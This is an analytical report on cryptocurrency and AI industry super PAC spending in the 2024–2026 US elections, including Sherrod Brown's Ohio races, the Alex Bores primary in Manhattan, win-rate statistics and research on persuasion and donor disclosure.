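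House Democrats had also begun to move toward the industry before the 2024 election. After Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, sided with the industry in the Senate's vote on the SEC rule, House Democratic leaders decided not to urge members to vote against FIT21, Fortune (2024) reported. Seventy-one House Democrats voted for FIT21, and 78 voted for the Clarity Act 14 months later, a little over a third of the Democrats who voted each time. Brown's defeat came between the two votes, so it cannot have changed many minds on this question. Fairshake's threat could have influenced House Democrats before the first vote, since it had already attacked Porter, but the story of Brown's defeat impressed AI donors most.

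The biggest change between 2024 and 2025 was in the White House. Biden vetoed the repeal of the SEC rule, according to Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*. Trump signed the GENIUS Act and put Paul Atkins, a former industry adviser, in charge of the SEC. Much of the relief cryptocurrency companies received came from the SEC, without any new law.

Money may have helped to win over Trump too. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was sceptical of cryptocurrency until leading figures in the industry supported his 2024 campaign, and that his family then invested in the business. In an early count, White found that cryptocurrency companies and executives had given Trump's PACs $74 million for the 2026 elections, in addition to the inaugural gifts. But winning over a president with donations is different from threatening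 to defeat members of Congress, and his family's profits would explain his change of mind at least as well as the donations would.

The banks' position also made the GENIUS Act easier to pass. Ferguson and colleagues write that the act appeared to ban interest payments on stablecoins, which would have competed with bank deposits, and that this helped persuade banking groups not to oppose it strongly. AI donors who want preemption face organised opposition from governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners, so the comparison with stablecoins is imperfect.

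### A study of Democratic votes

Ferguson and colleagues also tested statistically whether money predicted how House Democrats voted on the two bills. They counted contributions from companies, investors and lobbyists with clear ties to cryptocurrency and left out technology investors with only minor holdings. For the GENIUS Act, each extra $1,000 that a member had received raised the odds of a yes vote by 0.2%. In symbols:

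odds with the money = odds without it × 1.002^(D/1,000)

D is the total contributions in dollars. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. For a Democrat who would otherwise have an even chance of voting yes, the formula gives these results:

| Contributions | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| $1,000 | 50.05% |
| $100,000 | About 55% |
| $500,000 | About 73% |

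A typical capped gift would therefore make almost no difference, but some members received hundreds of thousands of dollars. The odds of a yes vote also rose by 7.4% for each extra percentage point of households in a member's district earning over $200,000, about the same increase as for $36,000 in contributions. They rose with the district's share of Hispanic residents too. Ferguson and colleagues think this may reflect the argument that cryptocurrency makes it cheaper to send money to relatives abroad. If so, some members may have responded to a policy argument that mattered to their constituents.

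The more conservative Democrats were more likely to vote yes, and the model controls for ideology. But general ideology poorly predicts a member's view of stablecoins, so the selection problem remains.

An earlier study by three of the same researchers looked only at Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which makes existing agreement with the donors a less likely explanation for its results. Each additional $100,000 in contributions raised the odds that a member later voted to weaken the law by 13.9%. A similar test for cryptocurrency would start with Democrats who opposed FIT21 in 2024 and ask whether money predicts which of them supported the Clarity Act in 2025.

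Neither study measures the threat that made Fairshake famous, because both relate votes only to the money that members received.

The Senate's vote on the Clarity Act is better evidence of the threat's effect. Fairshake had more money than ever and had publicized it, yet no Democrat voted for the bill. Opposing it together may have protected them, since even a very rich network cannot attack 46 senators at once, and only about a third of senators face an election in any one cycle. Legislators may be easier to frighten when few of them oppose a bill. The threat could still have won concessions while senators were negotiating the text.

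### Brown's return in 2026

Brown got another chance because JD Vance, Ohio's other senator, resigned to become vice president. Governor Mike DeWine appointed the Republican Jon Husted to the seat in January 2025, and Husted supported both the GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act. A special election in November 2026 filled the seat for the last two years of the term.

News reports give very different sums for the industry's spending on this race, mostly because they cover different dates and groups.

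| Sum | Published | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $46 million | 21 October | Defend American Jobs | Tomlin |
| $5.9 million | 21 October | Digital Freedom Fund, a separate PAC backed by the Winklevoss twins | Tomlin |
| More than $55 million | 22 October | The Fairshake network, including a new $9 million | Political Wire |
| More than $60 million | 2 November | Cryptocurrency PACs, as counted by Americans for Financial Reform | NJTODAY.NEWS |
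| More than $64 million | 4 November | All cryptocurrency PACs | White; Grigera Naón |

Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026) quotes Politico for the third figure, $55 million, which is Tomlin's $46 million plus another $9 million. Adding the Digital Freedom Fund gives about $61 million, in line with NJTODAY.NEWS's *Crypto PACs pour more than $60 million into Ohio Senate race* (2026). Spending in the last days of the campaign can account for the gap between that and the final sum, which Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, divides into more than $40 million for Husted and $24 million against Brown. The best figures are therefore $64 million spent by the industry, including at least $55 million by Fairshake. They may be too low, because the Washington Examiner also reported $8 million from a conservative super PAC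 and its sister group that support pro-cryptocurrency candidates.

Brown won, leading Husted by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the vote counted, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credit Brown's emphasis on the cost of living.

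Fairshake spent over a third more opposing Brown's return than it had spent to remove him, but this time he won. His win weakens the claim that Fairshake was responsible for his defeat in 2024, though it doesn't prove that the group's advertisements had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. National politics explains both results better than the industry's spending does, because Brown lost when Trump was carrying the state easily and won when Trump had become unpopular.

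### How safe seats raise a win rate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White separated the races where Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite from the competitive ones.

| Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Its candidate was favoured | 74 of 74 | 100% |
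| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| White's two groups combined | 84 of 92 | 91% |

White's groups add up to one fewer race and two fewer wins than Fairshake's total, which barely changes the win rates. Some results may still have been uncertain, or the two counts may treat a few races differently.

If favoured candidates always win, the headline rate is:

s + (1 – s)c

Here s is the share of races in which the candidate was favoured, and c is the win rate in the others. For Fairshake, s is 74/92, or 80%, and c is 56%, which gives an overall win rate of 91%. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have reported an 80% win rate. If it had supported only ten favourites and had the same record in competitive races, it would have won 20 of 28 races, or 71%.

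Coin tosses would produce at least ten wins in 18 races about 41% of the time, so Fairshake's record is not evidence that its money worked. The money may still have helped, because some of the candidates Fairshake backed may have started well behind.

The 91% win rate that Fairshake claimed for 2024 has the same weakness. White does not give a similar breakdown of Fairshake's races, but she gives one for the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning, and 32 were already in office. AI donors who took Fairshake's win rate as proof that the method worked were probably looking at candidates who were already likely to win.

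Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing causes. But this result depends heavily on Ohio. Excluding that race, roughly $22 million of the remaining $100 million went to losing causes.

The network did better in primaries than in November. It won only one of its four competitive general elections, in Nebraska. If White counted each race once, the network won nine of the other 14 competitive contests, or 64%. Across the industry, super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million supported winners. They also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for the Senate in Illinois, but she won the primary and then the seat. Two House candidates whom the industry had tried to stop in their primaries also won in November.

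White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress rests on fear and that legislators now have much less reason to be afraid. This is convincing for general elections, where a party's national popularity can matter more than even $64 million, but less so for members in safe seats. They can lose only in a primary, where a few million dollars goes much further.

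## What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The two AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. Nearly all the candidates they supported there won, but several had been ahead before the money arrived.

### The spring primaries

Texas and North Carolina voted on 3 March 2026, and Illinois voted two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports how much Leading the Future spent on some of the Republicans it backed. The Blaze, citing Business Insider, reports the sums for two Illinois Democrats.

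| Candidate | Primary | Support from Leading the Future | Advantage beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican, Texas 8th | $500,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Tom Sell | Republican, Texas 19th | $579,000 early in the runoff | 40% of the first-round vote | Runoff |
| Chris Gober | Republican, Texas 10th | $750,000 | Had been chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC | Won |
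| Laurie Buckhout | Republican, North Carolina 1st | $500,000 | Had been the party's nominee in 2024 | Won |
| Melissa Bean | Democrat, Illinois 8th | $1.1 million | Former member of Congress | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Democrat, Illinois 2nd | $1.4 million | Former member of Congress | Lost |

Steinmann and Sell were strong candidates without the network's help, so their results are weak evidence that its money worked. Gober, Buckhout, Bean and Jackson ran in more open contests, with no incumbent from their own party, and three of them won. If each had faced two equally strong rivals and the advertising had made no difference, at least three of the four would have won about 11% of the time. All four started with some advantage, so the actual probability of that result without the advertising is probably higher.

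Matt Brown (2026) of the Associated Press wrote in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that the two industries mostly lost in that state. Cryptocurrency groups spent most of the losing money, above all against Juliana Stratton. According to White, they also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won. Fortune reported that Ford had supported state legislation to regulate both industries. Leading the Future spent $2.5 million supporting Bean and Jackson, one of whom won.

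Groups that want stricter AI rules spent more than $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee, an incumbent North Carolina Democrat, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Transformer's tracker records a win in her district. Axios described Public First's results on the first night as mixed, while CNBC counted only one defeat in the group's 11 races by July. Both accounts can be true if some of its candidates won only after a runoff.

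Leading the Future then moved into more Republican primaries. It pledged $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, all in districts that Fox News called reliably Republican. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. Leading the Future also pledged $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to a Fox report that the radio station WFMD republished.

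By the end of June it had spent more than $24 million on primaries, according to a CNBC article posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Only one of the 26 candidates it had supported in completed primaries had lost. That candidate must be Jackson, so Sell must have won his runoff.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The most expensive race involving AI money was the Democratic primary on 23 June for the Manhattan seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one, so whoever won the primary would in effect win the seat.

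Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He previously worked for the data company Palantir and cited ethical concerns when he left, according to Fortune (2026). In an essay for The Nation, Bores recalled learning on 16 November 2025 that Leading the Future had made him its main target. Three weeks later, the network promised to spend at least $10 million against him. He wrote that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him to deter other politicians from regulating AI.

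Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad in December. It then spent $326,000 on another, which claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. City & State (2026) reported that Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad "false and defamatory", but Think Big kept running it. The network was attacking Bores for working at Palantir, which one of its own backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded.

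Public First and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent heavily on the other side. Three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In another, a robotic voice said it was the AI super PAC that Trump's largest donors had created to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class, according to Fortune (2026).

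Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reports that Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 11%. Lasher had worked for Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had also worked, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, according to Campbell and Wuthmann's *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (2026).

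In his victory speech, Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. On protecting children, jobs and the environment, he told them, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Leading the Future had therefore helped to defeat the RAISE Act's sponsor, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. He also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The defeated candidate would probably have made AI regulation his main cause in Congress, but Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda.

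Neither side could easily claim victory. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that a backlash had carried him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat.

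Calvin may be right that the attacks helped Bores. They may have angered voters, but they also brought him national attention and a great deal of money. The groups supporting him outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, and Public First might have spent much less if nobody had attacked him. His rise from single digits to 35% is therefore poor evidence of how voters react to AI money.

It is also hard to show that Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher had been expected to win, according to Rogelberg. For the attacks to have decided the race, they would have had to lower Bores's share of the vote by more than four percentage points, or by more than two if every voter he lost went to Lasher. Without the attacks, Bores would also have had less money from Public First.

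### How much the networks spent on Bores

Published totals for this one race range from $17 million to $39 million. They differ mainly in which groups they include.

| Total | For Bores | Against Bores | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $17 million | More than $10 million | More than $7 million | An early count of groups linked to the two camps | Fortune |
| $21.3 million | – | – | The two networks only, from a count published on 29 October | Sledge |
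| About $23 million | About $15 million | $8.1 million | The two networks only, from a count published on 5 November | Stan |
| About $26 million | About $18 million | About $8 million | The networks and Larsen's super PAC, citing Politico | City & State |
| $27 million | $19 million | $8 million | All AI super PACs for and against Bores, as of 26 June | Rogelberg |
| More than $39 million | – | – | All outside groups, including Bloomberg's | Campbell and Wuthmann |

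Larsen's super PAC spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Adding that to Stan's $23 million gives a little over $26 million, so the estimates of $23 million, $26 million and $27 million agree closely. Sledge's figure for the same two networks is nearly $2 million lower than Stan's, possibly because Sledge and Stan counted different affiliates.

Rogelberg writes that the two AI companies spent the $27 million, which confuses the companies with the networks and their other donors.

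Some national totals seem to leave out the Bores primary. In late October, Rouhandeh reported that pro-AI groups had spent about $29 million and AI-sceptical groups $21 million. But the second figure includes only $11 million in support of candidates, less than Public First alone had spent on Bores. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, about a third of it on this primary, so leaving it out would explain most of the gap between that total and Rouhandeh's combined $50 million. The average for the other 67 seats was about $790,000.

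Public First won ten of its first 11 races but lost roughly half of its primary money on one candidate, Bores. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent at least $24 million of that, so Public First spent no more than about $27 million, including at least $13 million on Bores. By the end of June, Leading the Future had lost only the $1.4 million it spent on Jackson, about 6% of its primary spending, if the attack on Bores counts as a success.

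### The retreat to safe seats

The networks still had money after the primaries. Leading the Future had about $31 million in July, and Axios expected the biggest spending might still be ahead. Carson had said Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the campaign. But the two networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election by the end of October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. That is about $3 million if the 5% is a share of the $59.2 million the networks spent on the primaries and the general election combined.

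Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked the data centre buildout. Visible help from the industry might well have harmed candidates, which would give the networks a reason to stay away.

But the networks had always preferred safe seats, and contested Senate races attract so much other money that a few million dollars may hardly be noticed. Leading the Future also finished with more than $20 million unspent. That could simply mean it ran short of good opportunities, and in Chamon and Kaplan's model, a reserve can influence members of Congress after the election. Sam Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

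### Results in the competitive races

White counted a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent publication, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side in late October. AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money in 16 competitive races, and news organisations had called 12 of them by the morning after the election. The two AI networks had spent money in five of those 12. Leading the Future had also supported Flint in Montana, where the result was still unclear.

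| Race | Network and its side | Amount | Result by 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Too close to call |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
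| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

The amounts for Graham and Flint come from Stan, and the others come from White, who puts the Graham figure at nearly $4.1 million. Leading the Future had lost both of its races decided by then, after spending $5.3 million on them. Public First had won two of its three, but slightly more than half of the $1.8 million it spent on them went to Marques, who lost.

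These figures combine spending from different stages of the campaign. The networks supported Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts in their primaries, which all three won. Advertising may have helped Buckhout and Marques win their nominations, but nominees who lose in November cannot vote on AI bills. The Guardrails Alliance, a group on the other side of the AI debate, then spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election.

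Public First's better record is weak evidence that voters prefer stricter AI rules, because the candidates' party explains the results at least as well. Democrats won 11 of the 12 competitive races that White lists. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. A network that opposed the Republican in all 12 races would have been on the winning side in 11, whatever its policy on AI. In *Fortune*'s count of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI camp also lost.

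Several of these races had not looked competitive when the networks chose them. Flint was running in a district that Fox News had called reliably Republican, and new boundaries had made Buckhout's and Marques's districts more favourable to their party. The networks had picked likely winners, but it became a very bad year for Republicans.

Smaller AI groups did no better. White found that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races, and all four lost. On the other side, Rouhandeh reports that AI-sceptical groups spent more against Jon Husted in Ohio than against anyone else. He lost, but he was already behind in the polls when they spent the money.

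Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. That is true of the competitive races, but counting cryptocurrency money with AI money makes the AI industry's losses look much larger than they were. White counts $74.7 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio.

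White found that in safe seats, by contrast, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race where they backed the favourite. She does not give separate win counts for the two AI networks, but as with Fairshake, wins by favourites would be weak evidence of what the money achieved.

White's *Election results* covers primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their money was on the winning side, because they lost most often where they spent most.

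### What research on advertising predicts

Experiments on campaigning suggest that outside groups should have more influence in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments, most of which tested mail, phone calls or visits to voters' homes. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. It did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot choose by party.

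Television advertising may be somewhat more effective. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that received different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. They found that advertising persuaded some voters and had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so an advertisement is more likely to tell them something new.

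The effects also fade quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with a Texas governor's campaign to randomise when and where about $2 million of advertising ran. The ads raised his support strongly at first, but most of the gain soon disappeared. If Democratic voters in Manhattan reacted similarly, Think Big's December and January ads would have had little direct effect on a vote in June.

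In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found less difference between types of election. They showed advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Watching one changed people's intended vote by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the effects were similarly small in the primaries and the general election. But most people already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which they don't have of a first-time candidate for the House.

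The AI networks should therefore have had the best chance of changing a result when they backed a little-known candidate in an open primary and faced little opposing spending. Gober's race came close to this, since American Mission paid for nearly half the advertising supporting him. The networks had less chance of changing the result in New York. Both sides spent millions there, so their advertising probably cancelled out in part, and Lasher had well-known supporters and $10 million from Bloomberg.

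In November the networks had to work against party loyalty and an unpopular president. Several hundred thousand dollars was unlikely to save a House candidate in those conditions, and $4.8 million was not enough to save Graham. Advertising may have narrowed these defeats, but a small effect changes the winner only in an extremely close race.

### Friendly members in safe seats

The best case for the networks' strategy rests on the primaries. Whoever wins the nomination in a safe seat can stay in Congress for many years, so a few hundred thousand dollars spent at the right moment could still help the industry long after the 2026 elections. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that the industry may only want "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can sometimes block a bill even when they are too few to pass one.

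However, even a successful primary campaign may add few such members. Suppose a network spends $16 million supporting 25 candidates. Fifteen would win without help, and advertising raises the other ten candidates' chances from 50% to 70%. On average, 22 of the 25 win, compared with 20 without the spending. The network can report an 88% success rate, but it has added only two members, at $8 million each.

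Those two members would change policy only if they voted differently on AI from the candidates they defeated. In a Republican primary where every serious candidate supports Trump's plans for AI, the network might gain gratitude and access but no extra vote. AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting candidates in at least seven Texas races by April, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Some of these candidates probably already shared their backers' views, as Roberts suggested when he described the networks as searching for "kindred spirits".

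Much smaller gifts may have bought access more reliably, because donors who supported both parties had some connection to the next Congress whoever won. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists direct contributions from AI companies and executives to candidates in races where their super PACs did not spend. These donors gave about $109,000 to the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,000 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. In North Carolina's Senate race they gave $99,500 to the Democrat Roy Cooper, who won, and $37,000 to the Republican he defeated.

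The networks also hoped to influence politicians whom they never supported or attacked. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to regulate AI without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising political support to legislators who led the push for regulation. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would arrive to destroy them if they took up the issue. Bores's race supports both the warning and the promise, since he lost but other groups spent about $18 million to help him.

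The spending does not seem to have frightened candidates much. In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to make an example of Bores, but by the autumn, four months after his defeat, more candidates were taking his side. Sledge was seeing general election candidates in several races try to present themselves as the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation.

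## When large donations become a liability for candidates

By the autumn of 2026, some candidates were telling voters about the AI money behind their opponents, betting that a donation can lose a candidate more votes than it gains. For that to happen, voters have to learn who is paying, usually from an opponent who links the donor to something unpopular. They then have to conclude that the candidate will serve the donor, and enough of them have to change their votes to outweigh those the advertising won.

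### Where the chain can break

Most voters never learn who funds an advertisement. Federal law requires a super PAC to name itself in its television advertisements, but not its donors. Nothing in the names American Mission, Think Big or Jobs and Democracy suggests AI. Bland names can even help a super PAC. Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print*, a policy brief on an experiment with campaign disclaimers, reports that people generally found unknown interest groups credible and took their advice, so a name like "Citizens for Safety" could mislead them.

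The later steps can fail too. An opponent may lack the money to spread the story, or may have similar donors. Voters may assume that every politician owes somebody a favour. Those who most dislike the donor may already oppose the candidate, so the donation would not lose their votes.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the number of people who find out:

net change in votes = N(rp – kd)

N is the number of voters, r is the share who see the advertising, and p is the share of those viewers it wins over. k is the share of voters who learn about the donor, and d is the share of those people who desert the candidate as a result. If 300,000 people vote, 60% see the advertising and it wins over 1% of those viewers, the candidate gains 1,800 votes. The table shows how many of the voters who learn about the donor would have to desert to cancel that gain.

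| Voters who learn about the donor | Share of them who must desert |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

A large donation is almost certainly worth having if only a few newspaper readers know about the donor, but if the opponent makes the donor a main theme of the campaign, even mild disgust among voters is enough to make the money a liability.

### Experiments on naming the donors

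Outside groups have an advantage over candidates when they run attack ads. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov showed people the same negative ad attributed to the opposing candidate, to an invented group, or to no one. Washington Monthly (2012) reports that the group's version worked better than the candidate's because people punished a candidate who attacked openly. *Attacks without consequence*, by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, describes three similar experiments and also finds that candidates gain when a group does their "dirty work".

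Naming a group's donors can remove the advantage its attack ads have over a candidate's. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) varied who sponsored a fictional attack ad, whether the group had small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or from the ad itself. Once people knew about the donors, the group's attack was only as effective as a candidate's. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones, which suggests that disgust at rich donors did not drive the result.

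*Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) used a real ad from Missouri's 2010 Senate race. American Crossroads, a super PAC co-founded by the Republican strategist Karl Rove, had made it to attack the Democrat Robin Carnahan. According to Raw Story (2013), 1,213 people watched the ad, and some then received information about the group. A list of the group's top five donors and their donations made the ad less effective, and an article explaining that the group kept its donors secret weakened it more. A news article naming the top donors seemed to have no effect.

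The two research teams then ran a larger test together. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,020 people online and showed them an attack ad against Mike Erickson, a fictional state senator. The versions differed only in the disclaimer at the end. One disclaimer named the top donors to the fictional group behind the ad, including a person who had given $3 million and a technology company that had given $1.1 million.

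Every version of the advertisement lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. Naming the donors reduced the damage slightly compared with having no disclaimer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all versions, only 16% of people said they would vote for Erickson. His support was significantly higher among people who saw the donors' names than among those who read that the group did not disclose its donors.

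That last result is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment, in which secrecy did the most harm. Dowling and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle. It was half a sentence in a disclaimer, which is easier to miss than the whole article about secrecy used in 2013. If the earlier result is right, Public First may be more exposed to a backlash than Leading the Future, because the nonprofit that leads its network does not name most of its donors.

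These experiments suggest that information about donors weakens an advertisement, but it did not make the 2016 advertisement counterproductive. Erickson's opponent was still much better off with the millionaires' help than without it.

Real campaigns could produce larger effects than experiments with an invented technology company, because many people already have strong opinions of Elon Musk or data centres, and an opponent can repeat a donor's name for months. The effects could also be smaller, because participants in these experiments learned about the donors immediately and had few other reasons to prefer one candidate. In experiments where people also know the candidates' parties and ideologies, most of the effect of financial information disappears. Money from outside the state is an exception, which could matter here because many of the largest AI donors live in California.

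### Polls on candidates with AI backing

Politico paid for a poll of 2,035 American adults in April 2026. TokenPost reports that people were less likely to support candidates aligned with groups seeking weaker AI regulation than candidates who favoured stricter oversight. About 41% thought special-interest groups had too much power in American politics, while 23% thought their influence was balanced. The polling company, Public First, is separate from the super PAC network of the same name.

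This comparison describes a group's aims as well as its funders, so it suggests that Leading the Future's support would hurt a candidate more than Public First's would. That difference would matter only if voters knew each network's aims, and the networks' advertisements seldom mention AI.

*Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), a report on the progressive news site Common Dreams, describes an October poll that found AI campaign money more toxic than money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby that many Democratic candidates had disowned. A ranking of unpopular donors does not measure how many votes candidates lose by taking each donor's money. Maia Hibbett, managing editor of The Intercept, said that month that AIPAC's candidates were still winning more often than not. AIPAC may choose likely winners, as the AI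 networks do, but its record shows that a widely disliked donor can still back many successful candidates.

A third poll, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post, was about the technology instead of the donors. It found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Opponents can therefore link a candidate's AI donors to something unpopular.

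Polls probably exaggerate how many votes candidates lose by taking large donations. People can easily tell a pollster that a donor would put them off a candidate, but acting on that in an election may mean voting for a party they dislike.

### Elon Musk in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin's April 2025 state Supreme Court election, the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, faced the conservative Brad Schimel, a former state attorney general. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting Schimel. Musk also campaigned in person and handed $1 million cheques to two voters at a rally.

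Musk's spending on the race was highly visible in Wisconsin. He was then leading the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and his car company, Tesla, was challenging a state law that kept it from opening its own dealerships. Democrats presented the election as a contest between the people and Musk, and Crawford called her opponent "Elon Schimel" in a debate. She won by ten points, five months after Trump narrowly carried the state.

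Many commentators concluded that Musk had cost Schimel the race. Similar elections give that view only limited support.

| Wisconsin election | Musk's spending | Lead of the liberal or Democratic-backed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, April 2023 | None | 11 points |
| Supreme Court, April 2025 | More than $20 million | 10 points |
| Superintendent of schools, April 2025 | Nothing comparable | 6 points |

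Schimel did slightly better than the conservative candidate in 2023, who also had a billionaire backer, but not one who spent as much as Musk. He did about four points worse than the Republican-backed candidate for superintendent on the same day. The same-day comparison may be better because it holds the political mood constant. But a court race that could decide the state's abortion law and congressional districts differs from a contest over schools, and Crawford also had millions of dollars from national donors.

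Musk may have raised turnout on both sides. Schimel received about 1.06 million votes, more than the 1.02 million the liberal candidate won with in 2023, but Crawford received 1.3 million. Musk's money and the reaction against it could each have drawn several hundred thousand people to the polls and roughly cancelled each other out.

Schimel was also an imperfect example of a status quo candidate, meaning one who defends present policy or the party establishment against a rival who promises change. The president's party supported him, but he was asking voters to end the court's liberal majority. Musk was an unusual donor because voters who disliked his work in government could punish him by voting against Schimel. They might have done so even if Musk had only endorsed Schimel without donating.

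### Andrew Cuomo's donors in New York

The New York mayoral race of 2025 fits the definition better. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor, ran on his experience and had the support of most of the Democratic establishment in the primary. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist in the State Assembly, promised to freeze rents for about a million apartments and raise taxes on the rich. Fix the City, a super PAC supporting Cuomo, raised about $25 million for the primary, including $8.3 million from Michael Bloomberg and $1 million from the delivery company DoorDash.

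Mamdani told voters that billionaires were trying to buy the election. He won the primary in June by 56% to 44% in the final round of counting. Cuomo then ran as an independent, again with millions of dollars from wealthy donors, and lost in November by 51% to 41%.

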